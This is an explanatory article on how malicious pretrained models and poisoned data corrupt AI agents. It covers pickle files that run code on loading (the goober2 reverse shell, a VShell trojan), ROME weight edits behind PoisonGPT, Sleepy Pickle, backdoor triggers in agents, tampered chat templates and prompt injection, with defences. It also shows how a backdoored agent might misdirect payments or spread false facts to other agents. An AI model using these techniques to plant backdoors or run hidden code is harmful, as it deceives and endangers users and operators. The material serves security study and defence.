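# How malicious pretrained models and poisoned data corrupt AI agents

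## What an agent takes in and what a downloaded model contains

An AI agent is a program that uses a machine-learning model, usually a large language model, to carry out tasks for a person, such as reading email, searching the web, running commands or paying bills. The term has no settled definition. In its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues a user's goals using external tools. That covers anything from a chatbot that can run code to a group of agents that hand work to one another.

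Developers of agents commonly start from a pretrained model, one that somebody else has trained. Many download it from a model hub, a public site where anyone, including an attacker, can publish models and datasets. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, held around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel et al., 2026). A malicious model can harm the person who downloads it in three ways. Its files can run code when a program opens them, its weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model computes) can carry hidden behaviour, and its text template can slip instructions into every prompt. Tampered data can corrupt even a model whose publisher is honest.

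### The perceive, reason, act cycle

Designers usually describe an agent's work as a loop. In *The agent function*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, the agent first perceives by gathering events, sensor readings or signals from other programs and updating its internal picture of the situation. It then reasons by weighing that picture against its goals, and finally acts. The action changes something in the world, and the agent perceives the change on the next turn. An agent built around a language model follows this loop quite literally. It carries out a step based on the model's output and then puts the result back into the model's input, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. Whatever a tool or web page returns therefore becomes part of the next prompt.

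An agent's perception layer receives and interprets input before the agent reasons and acts. According to AWS's security guidance, this input can be user prompts, documents, sensor data, responses from other software or messages from other agents.

Some writers use "perception layer" to mean the material an agent takes in, while others use it to mean the part of the agent that interprets that material. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey, uses the first sense when it describes attacks on the perception layer as exploiting the agent's ability to process untrusted content from outside. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the second, treating perception as a step that encodes the state of the outside world into an internal observation. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes both receiving and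 interpreting in its definition.

Both senses matter because they suggest different defences. A developer can filter incoming content, but the interpreter is often a downloaded model, and a corrupted interpreter can turn harmless content into a harmful observation. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical case: an image-captioning model responds to a certain visual pattern by writing a caption that contains an instruction, and a second agent reads the caption as input. The picture itself need not contain any text. In simpler agents, the same language model reads the document and decides what to do about it, so the interpreter and the reasoner share any fault.

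The AWS guidance therefore seems too optimistic about the perception layer when the component that interprets an agent's documents is a learned model from an unknown source. AWS holds that this layer can largely rely on conventional security controls and that AI brings new problems in the reasoning layer. That view is more plausible for the software that delivers the documents to the agent.

### What is in a model repository

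A hub keeps each model in a repository, which is a folder of files. The typical parts are these:

| Part | Typical file | What it holds | Does it run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model.safetensors` or `pytorch_model.bin` | The learned numbers | Safetensors: no. Pickle-based files: yes, on loading |
| Configuration | `config.json` | The model's structure and settings | No |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json` | The vocabulary and the rules for cutting text into units | No |
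| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or an entry in another file | A short program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | Yes, whenever software builds a prompt with it |
| Optional Python code | `modeling_*.py`, `hubconf.py` and similar | Instructions for building an unusual model | Yes, on loading, if the user permits it |

The configuration describes how to build the model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) notes that a missing or inconsistent configuration often makes the model fail to start, even if the weights are good. The tokenizer is plain data, but it can be very large. In the experiments in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), researchers fed repository files to a language model. Oversized tokenizer files caused many of the errors, and the researchers ended up supplying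 the vocabulary size and small samples of the entries instead. So before using a model, people don't read through even the files that execute nothing.

Whether model weights are safe to open depends on their file format. Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to files, produces small programs that run when loaded. Safetensors stores only numbers and their descriptions. GGUF, which is common for running language models locally, packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file, where a user can easily overlook the template.

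A standard model needs only a configuration file, but a model with a new design may also need the optional Python code. A researcher who invents a new way of encoding word positions, for example, has to ship the code that applies the weights in that way. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a widely used Chinese language model, whose repository includes a Python configuration file. A user who loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True` allows the loading library to download and run that file with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine. The researchers searched 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories for a "custom code" tag or file names that indicate such code, and found 36,697 matches, or 1.74%. They did not measure how many of these repositories contain malicious code. The count also leaves out pickle files and chat templates, so it does not show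 that the other 98% are safe.

Loading a Safetensors file executes no code, but the numbers in it determine what the agent does with every document it sees, so calling them "data" can be misleading. The format makes the file safe to open, but it doesn't ensure that the model will behave safely.

### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

The usual reference for these terms is a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes such rankings for software developers. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines data poisoning as manipulating the data used in pre-training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) or embedding (converting text into numerical vectors) to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. It also warns that models from shared repositories can carry malware in pickle files.

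European law distinguishes between data and model more sharply. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, which it defines as attacks on the training data set, and model poisoning, which it defines as attacks on "pre-trained components used in training". The duty covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for standalone systems and August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products. The phrase "used in training" fits a developer who trains a pretrained model further, but it fits less well when a firm runs a downloaded model unchanged, as many people do. A more useful definition of model poisoning is tampering with a pretrained model or its files before others reuse it.

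"Model poisoning" also has a narrower meaning in federated learning, where many participants train one model together by sending in updates. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's guide, uses the term in that setting only for malicious updates, not malicious data. NIST's definition, which is based on the attacker's control over the model's parameters, covers both meanings. NIST says model poisoning happens mostly in federated learning and the supply chain.

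A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a chosen input, called the trigger. In a simple computer vision example from NIST, adding a square of white pixels to an image makes a poisoned model return the attacker's label. Attackers use a trigger so that ordinary tests, which do not contain it, show nothing wrong.

Agents give an attacker more places to put a trigger. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes triggers that can be a keyword in the user's instruction, such as "sneaker", or the presence of a certain file in a directory the agent looks at. An earlier experiment called BadAgent, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews, tried both kinds. Triggers in the user's input made agents download a Trojan, and triggers in the surroundings made them click a malicious page element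 or buy a product of the attacker's choosing. The attacks succeeded in more than 85% of trials with the trigger present and never occurred without it. The main experiments favored the attacker by poisoning half of the fine-tuning data, although that half was no more than 500 examples.

NIST notes that a backdoor attack on a model that classifies or predicts requires control over both the training data and the input at the time of use. The second requirement is easy to meet for an agent that reads mail from strangers, because anyone can send it a message.

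AWS guidance uses "data poisoning" differently, for inputs that someone has subtly modified to bias an agent's reasoning, and lists it as a threat to the perception layer of a running agent. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) likewise places data poisoning at the input boundary, next to deceptive documents and manipulated screens. Under the definition in Article 15(5), an altered document like this does not count as poisoning, because the training data and the model are both intact. The Act calls inputs designed to make a model err "adversarial examples".

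The gap has since narrowed. OWASP (2026) has replaced the 2025 list with a new edition, in which poisoning is entry LLM05. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a training company's summary, the entry now also covers retrieval, meaning the documents a system looks up while answering. In this broad sense, data poisoning is tampering with the data that a model learns from or that an agent reads. The broad definition is convenient, but the two kinds of tampering need different remedies. An administrator can delete a tampered document, but tampered training data has already shaped the weights, so undoing its effect means retraining or replacing the model.

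### Three routes to harm

Suppose a small wholesaler builds an assistant to pay its invoices. The assistant opens the PDFs that suppliers email, compares them with the firm's orders and schedules payments through the bank's software interface. It runs on an office server and uses a model that a developer downloaded from a hub.

The developer could get a bad copy without being especially careless. Siddiq and colleagues describe the main ways this can happen with repositories that contain custom code, and these also apply to the other files. An attacker may publish an altered copy of a good model as an improved version, hijack a trusted publisher's account, or tamper with the files on their way to the user or in a local cache.

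**Code that runs on loading.** When the developer opens the model file, a hidden program in it runs with the privileges of the server account, copies the bank credentials and sends them out. This happens before the assistant has read its first invoice, and the model may work perfectly afterwards. Strictly speaking, this is an ordinary malware attack rather than an AI attack, because the model file only delivers the program.

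**Behaviour stored in the weights.** A model can carry malicious behaviour in its weights even if its file opens cleanly and runs no foreign program. The wholesaler's assistant might pay the right suppliers for months, then enter a different account number when an invoice has a particular phrase in its footer. An attacker can plant such behaviour by publishing weights that already contain it. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes two other methods. The attacker can add poisoned examples to the data a developer uses for fine-tuning, or compromise a web page or tool so that one agent records bad demonstrations and another learns from them. The wholesaler cannot count on removing the behaviour by training the model on its own old invoices, since researchers cited by NIST have found backdoors that survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

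**Instructions added to the prompt.** In this variant the weights are also sound, but the chat template contains an extra instruction, such as a rule that small payments need no check against an order. The template inserts this instruction every time the assistant prepares text for the model. The developer never wrote it and does not see it in the application's own code. The model follows it because it appears among the instructions that normally come from the developer.

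Malware in the file attacks the computer, whereas a backdoor or an altered template corrupts the assistant's decisions, causing it to do harm with permissions the firm gave it.

### Where prompt injection differs

Prompt injection is better known than the attacks above and easily confused with them. NIST defines it as exploiting the way an application joins untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. A language model receives instructions and data through one channel, so text meant as data can work as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum separates direct injection, where the user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, where the text is in a web page, document or tool result that the agent retrieves. Its example of indirect injection is an e-mail with hidden instructions that make a mail agent collect sensitive messages and forward them to the sender.

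For the wholesaler, this would be a PDF invoice containing an instruction, in white type on a white background, for the assistant to send the money elsewhere. Only the invoice is malicious, since the model came from an honest publisher and nobody has altered it.

Replacing the downloaded model and all its accompanying files with a copy known to be clean, while keeping the same invoices, removes the backdoor and the template's extra rule. It doesn't recover stolen credentials, and the injected sentence may well succeed again, because that attack never needed a tampered model. Keeping the bad model and removing every hostile invoice stops the injection, but the template still adds its rule and the backdoor can still be triggered.

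For agents, the location of the corruption is a better way to tell injection from poisoning than how long it lasts. Vectra AI distinguishes them by duration, because the effect of an injection typically ends with the session while poisoning persists until someone cleans the data or retrains the model. But many agents keep a memory between tasks, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that malicious input can be stored there and resurface much later.

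The distinction also affects what a filter can find. A filter that searches invoices for concealed commands may catch the white text. It is unlikely to catch a trigger, which can be an ordinary phrase such as a delivery note or a product name, and it will miss the template's extra line if it inspects only what comes in from outside. A spending limit enforced by the bank is more reliable because it restricts the payment whether an injected sentence, a backdoor or a template caused it. Against malware that ran when the developer opened the file, the limit helps only if the stolen credentials cannot be used to raise it.

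## A PyTorch model that opened a remote shell, 2024

In early 2024 a new Hugging Face user called baller423 uploaded a repository named goober2. It contained a model file for PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks. Loading the file gave a stranger control of the user's computer. JFrog, a security company that scans new uploads to Hugging Face several times a day, published the main account of the case, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*. Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024) reported the case on February 28. In both titles, "backdoor" refers to a way into the computer, not to triggers or hidden behaviour in the model's weights.

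The file contained code for a reverse shell. A shell is a program that carries out typed commands, and a reverse shell makes the victim's machine connect to the attacker's and run whatever commands the attacker types. Attackers prefer this direction because firewalls usually block incoming connections but allow most outgoing ones. The code in goober2 checked the operating system, then started either a standard Unix shell or PowerShell, the Windows equivalent. The person at the other end could then read, change or delete anything the victim's account could, and install more software.

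JFrog never established who baller423 was. The address in the code belonged to KREONET, a South Korean network for universities and research institutes, which JFrog took as a possible sign that researchers were involved. After the model disappeared from the hub, JFrog found the same code with other addresses. One copy, star23/baller13, had a notice on its page telling people not to download it. To learn more, JFrog set up a honeypot, an isolated server stocked with fake secrets and the software a data scientist would have, and let it connect to the attacker's machine. The attacker sent no commands before the connection dropped a day later.

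The silence proves little, since either an attacker who recognised the decoy or a tester with no interest in using the connection might have stayed silent. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, found ten star23 models whose code pointed to machines in countries including Sri Lanka, Germany and Poland, and suspected that the uploader was using proxy servers to hide. The notice is better evidence for a careless experiment, because an attacker has no reason to warn people off. But users had reported another star23 model as dangerous, which JFrog took as a sign that they had fallen victim to it, and Hugging Face blocked that model. Whatever the motive was, JFrog's criticism seems right, because a researcher can demonstrate a weakness without publishing a working exploit that connects to a real address.

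### How a pickle file runs

The attack did not need a bug in PyTorch. Zhao and colleagues explain that a PyTorch file ending in .pt, .pth or .bin is essentially a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside. Comments in the Chromium browser project's copy of Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a "pickle machine", a small interpreter built into Python. The interpreter carries out a sequence of opcodes, or single-step instructions, once each and in order, until it reaches one called STOP.

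The pickle machine keeps objects in a stack and a memo. Most opcodes add objects to the top of the stack or take them from it. The memo is a numbered store for objects that the program will use again. When the machine reaches STOP, it returns the object on top of the stack as the loaded result. It has no opcodes for loops, conditions or arithmetic.

Two of this limited machine's opcodes together let it call Python functions. GLOBAL looks up a function by name, importing its module if necessary, and puts the function on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. The function runs as ordinary Python, so the machine's limits don't apply to it.

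Sangaline (2017), in *Dangerous Pickles*, built a harmless file that prints a line when Python loads it. A slightly simpler file that prints the word "hello" would run like this:

| Step | Opcode | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLOBAL | Looks up Python's `print` function | `print` |
| 2 | MARK | Marks where the list of arguments begins | `print`, mark |
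| 3 | UNICODE | Adds a piece of text | `print`, mark, "hello" |
| 4 | TUPLE | Bundles everything above the mark into one group | `print`, ("hello") |
| 5 | REDUCE | Calls `print` with that group, so "hello" appears on the screen | `None` |
| 6 | STOP | Returns the top object | (finished) |

`print` returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". The word appears at step 5, before the loading function returns anything to the program that called it. An attack has the same structure but names a function that can do damage.

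An attacker cannot store a new function directly in the file, because pickle saves only a function's name and not its code, according to the official documentation, Python's *pickle*. Sangaline first tried hiding a message in a method of a custom class. The file worked on a machine where the class already existed but produced an error elsewhere. An attacker can avoid this problem by naming a function that every Python installation has, such as the built-in one that runs a piece of text as Python. The file then stores the attacker's program as a plain string, like "hello" in the table.

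Opcodes other than REDUCE can also be dangerous. *Never a dill moment* (2021), by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that GLOBAL can be dangerous by itself, because importing a module runs the code in it. Zhao and colleagues checked all of pickle's opcodes by hand and listed six that can lead to code execution. Apart from GLOBAL and REDUCE, these create objects from classes.

### The `__reduce__` method

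Python can generate these opcodes automatically. Some Python objects are awkward to save, for instance because part of their content is in another file, so a class can define a method called `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments needed to rebuild the object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a class for tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model's weights. Its `__reduce__` method returns the name of a file and a function that reads weights from it. When someone saves the object, Python calls `__reduce__` and writes the function's name and arguments into the pickle, along with an opcode that calls the function when the pickle is loaded.

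Python doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding the object. An attacker can write a class whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that runs commands, along with a command, then save an object of that class. The method runs on the attacker's computer during saving. The victim receives only the resulting opcodes, so there is no suspicious class to find. JFrog concluded that baller423 had inserted the reverse shell this way.

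Python's developers once tried to prevent this by making the loader refuse to call functions that nobody had marked as safe for unpickling. They removed the check in version 2.3, in 2003. Their reason, which Sangaline quotes, was that nobody had done the audit needed to show that it worked, so it gave a false sense of security. They replaced the check with a warning against loading pickles from untrusted sources.

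Model hubs then made this common practice. In January 2021, Trail of Bits raised the problem with the maintainers of PyTorch and its model hub and recommended a safer format. The maintainers said they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where third-party models came from. This answer was weak because few users had any way to check. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has used a restricted loader by default.

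### Why the model can still work

A program must rebuild a model before using it, and the hidden call runs during the rebuilding. The harmful code has therefore usually finished running before the model makes its first prediction, so testing the model's answers comes too late to prevent the damage. An attacker can also delay the code: Kellas and colleagues' threat model includes a pickle that replaces one of the model's methods with harmful code, which runs when the program first uses that method.

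A payload can run without damaging the model because loading a pickle returns only the object on top of the stack. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, tampered with thousands of real models by saving the payload first and the intact model after it. When such a file is loaded, the pickle machine makes the harmful call, leaves its result on the stack, builds the model on top of that result, and returns only the model at STOP. In a smaller demonstration, Trail of Bits researchers added a "Hello World!" message to a pickle containing a short list. Loading the file printed the greeting and returned the original list unchanged.

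The code in goober2 could hide in this way on Linux or a Mac, where it ran the shell in the background while loading continued. On Windows it waited for the command session to end, so the loading program would have appeared to freeze for as long as the attacker stayed connected.

### What the code could reach inside an agent

JFrog's case did not involve an agent, but the same kind of attack could also harm one. The pickle machine is part of the Python interpreter, so a payload runs inside the program that loads the model. If the wholesaler's invoice assistant loads its own model, the payload can steal the bank credentials and also copy the assistant's stored notes about suppliers, or rewrite them so that later tasks start from false information.

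The payload can also change what the agent reads. Python lets running code replace a function in the same process, so the payload could swap the function that reads PDFs for one that changes the account number. The model would then reason correctly about a false invoice. The payload could also alter a payment after the model had approved it, or call the bank's interface itself. None of these attacks changes the model's weights, so a developer who tested the model separately would find nothing wrong with it.

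How far the payload gets depends on how the developer has divided the system. Many agents send their prompts to a model that runs in a separate process or on another machine. A payload in the model file then runs on the model server, where it can read every prompt and change every reply but does not automatically get the bank credentials. Running the whole assistant in a container, a sealed-off environment on the same machine, helps less. It protects the server's other files but not the assistant's keys, which the assistant needs inside the container. A rule that lets the container connect only to the bank and the mail server would have stopped the reverse shell in goober2, but it would not stop a payload that misused the bank connection.

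Code that runs during loading can also change the model itself. Trail of Bits suggested in 2021 that such changes could depend on the time of day or the machine's name or network address. The company later developed the idea into a full technique in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024).

### How common such files have been

JFrog reported about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary of the findings, around 20% of the flagged models opened a reverse shell and 95% were PyTorch models. JFrog's report does not make clear how many were attacks. JFrog says it counted only models with real, harmful payloads, but it also says most "malicious" payloads came from researchers and bug-bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting security flaws. One such payload opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's own team had uploaded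 another model to show that it could get past Hugging Face's scanner.

Zhao and colleagues examined far more of the hub. They worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps an internal copy of Hugging Face, and ran their detection system on that copy for over three months. The system extracted the pickle from each model file, translated its opcodes back into readable code without running them, and looked for suspicious patterns, such as reading system information and then sending it over the network. Experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand and identified 91 malicious models among 705,991 model repositories, or about one per 7,800 repositories. Of these models, 76 used pickle or a close relative, and the other 15 hid code in a feature of Keras, another machine-learning library. The uploads dated from March 2022 to June 2024.

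The 91 include proofs of concept, which the reviewers categorized separately from remote control and theft of information. The total could also be too low, because the system could not open access-restricted repositories and might have missed well-disguised code. The number of "dangerous" function calls is a poor measure of the number of attacks. The researchers found `getattr`, a function on their danger list, 3,775 times in pickle files, but found no malicious use of it.

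Casey and colleagues first tested how many models an attacker could tamper with. They downloaded the 4,023 most popular repositories as of March 18, 2024, and found that 59% of the 22,834 model files used formats they considered unsafe. They then tried planting a harmless payload that wrote the word "HACKED" into a text file in 10,528 of these, and succeeded with 96%. Most of the failures came from missing software libraries.

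Both percentages make the risk look greater than it is. The 59% includes NumPy and ONNX files, which Zhao and colleagues class as not vulnerable to code injection. Files that use pickle, directly or through PyTorch and similar libraries, make up about 38% of the total. The 96% includes about 1,900 ONNX files in which the payload ran only because the researchers' own script extracted and executed it. Without ONNX and another format with the same limitation, the figure is 95%. Such a high rate is expected, because anyone who can load a pickle can save it again with a payload added, and it doesn't measure how many of the published files were malicious.

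To answer that second question, Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in a container and recorded every function and system call. They used the recordings to flag 86 files, then narrowed these to 14 by manual review. Three of the 14 opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a directory, and one printed "pwnd!". The other nine contained the same reverse shell with different addresses. To check for missed cases, the researchers manually inspected a random sample of 383 models and found nothing malicious.

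The two studies very likely counted some of the same files. Casey and colleagues print the same reverse shell code, apart from the address, that Zhao and colleagues print from a star23 model. One uploader may therefore account for most or all of the nine, and for at least ten of the 91. If that person was an experimenter, as the warning notice suggests, the 14 models may include no criminal attacks. Adding the totals together would probably count some files twice, and neither total is a count of attackers.

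Malicious pickles were thus very rare in 2024, but the pickle format itself was common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9% of the repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. For their experiments, they could gather only 82 known malicious pickles from the hub, which two earlier scanning projects had found.

### Cases that look like real attacks

*Pickle Files* (2022), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes three pickles, found in public repositories before goober2, that installed Cobalt Strike, Metasploit and Mythic. Security testers use these programs to simulate break-ins and criminals use them to carry out real ones, so their presence doesn't show whether the uploader meant harm.

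The evidence is stronger in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, which the security company last updated in July 2026. One Hugging Face account had uploaded four PyTorch .pth files. Rapid7's analysts found that loading them ran commands that downloaded another program. In two of the files, the command downloaded a script from the attacker's server and ran it without saving it to disk. Another file identified the processor type, then downloaded the main program from the same Hugging Face repository, so that download came from a site that a company's firewall would probably trust.

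The main program was a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker operate a computer remotely. The attacker had built it with VShell, a toolkit that can run commands, transfer files and work entirely in memory. VShell was originally a tool for security testers, but suspected Chinese state-sponsored groups have also used it. The trojan contacted its operator through Cloudflare Tunnel, a commercial service that concealed the location of the operator's server. A researcher who only wanted to prove that a pickle can run code would not have needed a trojan or a concealed server. Rapid7 did not identify the attacker or report any victims.

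Because the pickle only fetched the malware, the attacker could replace the program on the server at any time without changing the files on the hub. This also kept the files small. Two were 495 bytes long, far too small to contain a useful model, so the attacker evidently made no effort to include a working one as cover. Hugging Face was already showing a warning about the files when Rapid7's analysts looked at them.

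*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that was presented as Qwen2, a Chinese language model, but held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle with a reverse shell. It stayed on the hub for three days in March 2026 and recorded 108 downloads. Some of those may have come from automated scanners or from people who never loaded the file, so the number of victims may be lower. The account was called LQCTestingSpace, so this too may have been somebody's test. The same is true of "ballr7", one of the two so-called nullifAI models that the security firm ReversingLabs found in 2025. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* notes that its name closely resembles those in JFrog's report.

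## Changing what a model says: PoisonGPT and Sleepy Pickle, 2023 and 2024

An attacker can give people false answers through a model without controlling their computers. In 2023 Mithril Security, a company developing a tool to prove where models come from, demonstrated this with a model called PoisonGPT. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. The altered model named Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, as the first man on the moon.

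The account was called "EleuterAI", without the "h". Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name, so the trick depended on users overlooking the missing letter, as real attacks with look-alike names do. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page carried a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI and was for research only, with no mention of the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company that uploaded the model publicly admitted it was malicious.

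Huynh and Hardouin argued that a hub could not catch such a model with standard tests. They ran the original and the altered model on the ToxiGen benchmark, and the accuracies differed by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence, because ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises hateful statements about minority groups, which an edit about the moon landing should hardly affect. One question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but a hub doesn't know which question to ask.

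### How a rank-one edit works

Mithril used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study where language models store facts. These models turn each word or word fragment, called a token, into a vector (a list of numbers). The model's layers then update that vector one after another.

To find the layers that matter for a fact, the researchers ran a model three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which tended to make the model lose the answer, "Seattle". In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector from the first run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.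 Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

Meng and colleagues therefore treated a matrix W in that part of the layer as a lookup table. A vector k representing the subject goes in as a key, and the product Wk comes out as a value that encodes what the model associates with the subject. ROME changes one entry in three steps:

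1. It computes the subject's key, k\*, as an average over short random texts that end with the subject's name.
2. It searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer without changing its general description of the subject.
3. It replaces W with a new matrix, Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the subject now retrieves the new answer. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ multiplied by the single number (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small when k has little in common with k\*. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column multiplied by one row.

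Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 2,000 false facts in GPT-J, the model that Mithril later used. The edit made the false answer more probable than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they rephrased the question. For similar subjects whose old answer was still correct, the model preferred that answer in 83.0% of cases before the edit and 78.9% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the false facts just as reliably but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 10.3%. ROME's precision makes it attractive to an attacker, and the researchers warned that people could use it to add misinformation.

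Huynh and Hardouin overstated their result when they claimed that the model works accurately for every prompt except the target. Editing can do more damage to newer models. In *EditRisk-Bench*, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) used ROME to edit three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They inserted the false answer in 87% to 99% of cases, but only 41% to 50% of the answers that should have stayed the same did so. Yet when they planted false facts in Llama 3 8B, its scores on four general benchmarks fell by no more than 1.3 points, probably because few of the benchmark questions were related to the edited subjects.

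A single biased edit can also make a model's answers less fair in general, according to *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024), which covers five models and three editing methods.

An edited model may also contradict itself, because ROME changes an association in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" require separate edits. PoisonGPT might therefore have named Gagarin as the first man on the moon and still described his life correctly.

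### Sleepy Pickle

In June 2024 Trail of Bits published a technique called Sleepy Pickle. Like goober2, it uses code in a pickle file, but the code changes the model while it loads and leaves the stored weights unchanged.

The company's researchers demonstrated three outcomes. For the first, they used a modified version of ROME to prepare a small change to the weights of GPT-2 XL, then put the change and the code to apply it in a pickle file with the intact model. When a program loaded the file, the code changed the weights, and the model told users that drinking bleach cures the flu. The addition can make up less than 0.1% of the file. The code also checked the computer's time zone before acting, so a tester in another part of the world might have seen the model behave normally.

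In the other two demonstrations, the code left the weights unchanged and replaced the function that runs the model. In one, the new function recorded private data that users submitted and returned it when someone sent in a document containing a secret word. The attacker could collect the data through the application's normal interface, where a firewall would detect nothing unusual. The secret word works like a backdoor trigger, but the check for it is in ordinary program code rather than trained into the model. In the other demonstration, the new function added malicious links to the model's summaries of web pages.

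Trail of Bits points out that any pickle loaded alongside a model can corrupt it, not just the model file itself. Saving the model to a new file normally does not carry over the harmful code, but the company also built a variant that copies itself into the new file.

### What a file check would find

The two attacks call for nearly opposite checks:

| Check or precaution | PoisonGPT | Sleepy Pickle |
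|---|---|---|
| Searching the file for harmful code | Finds nothing, because the edit is only numbers | May find the code |
| Comparing the stored weights with the original | Reveals the edit | Shows no difference |
| Comparing a fingerprint of the whole file with the original's | Reveals a change | Reveals a change |
| Accepting only Safetensors files | Doesn't help | Prevents the attack |

Trail of Bits says that a static comparison cannot detect Sleepy Pickle's changes to the model. This is true of the weights, which don't change until the file loads. But the added code is already in the file, so a fingerprint of the whole file would differ from that of the genuine one. A user who loads the suspicious file to compare it also runs the code. Comparing the weights in memory afterwards would reveal the bleach edit if the time zone check had allowed it, but would not reveal the replaced functions.

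For an edit like PoisonGPT's, comparing the edited weights with the originals can reveal which subject was edited. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, subtracted the original weights from the edited ones and multiplied the difference by C. For a ROME edit, this cancels C⁻¹ in the formula, so every row of the result is a multiple of the subject's key. They then computed keys for a list of candidate subjects and looked for the best match. On one set of test facts in Llama 3 8B, this recovered more than 99% of the edited subjects. The researchers wanted to show that editing a model to remove private information can expose that information, but a defender could use the same calculation to find a planted falsehood.

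The calculation needs a list of candidate subjects that includes the right one, and the researchers assumed that they knew the editing method. It also needs an untampered copy of the original model. The comparison is most useful when the publisher claims to offer an exact copy, as a look-alike account does. If the publisher says the model was trained further, the weights are expected to differ.

### How an agent passes the error on

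In these demonstrations, the person who read the false answer could still doubt it, but an agent may use the answer in its next step or send it to other agents. In *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a group chat of five agents. They trained one agent to support its answers with detailed evidence, true or not, and used ROME to give it a false fact. All five then discussed the subject for three rounds.

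Afterwards, the four unaltered agents gave the false answer in 38% to 51% of cases on one of the two main sets of facts, depending on the model. Without the training in persuasion, the range was 23% to 47%. Some agents also saved the chats, and when they later answered from these records, with the edited agent gone, they repeated the falsehood in 27% to 51% of cases. Replacing the corrupted model would therefore not be enough, because the false statements would remain in the other agents' records.

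The experiment favored the attacker in some ways, since the agents had to discuss the edited subject and had no tools for checking facts, and the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024. Ju and colleagues report that the edited agents' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, changed by less than 0.5%. This means little for Gemma 7B, one of the three models, because it scored below 14% before the edit, while guessing among MMLU's four options would give about 25%.

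Models also seem to have trouble reasoning from a false fact inserted into their weights. In Mao and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, ROME inserted every false fact in a set of multi-step questions, but the model reached the matching final answer in only 21% of them, compared with 16% before the edit. An inserted fact may therefore often fail to affect an agent that has to combine several facts. It is even less likely to affect the wholesaler's invoice assistant, which reads account numbers from documents rather than recalling them from training. Code that replaces functions, like the swapped PDF reader in the earlier example, is a greater danger to that assistant. If an agent automatically opens the links in a summary, an added link could take it to the attacker's page before anyone reads the summary.

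### Detecting edited facts

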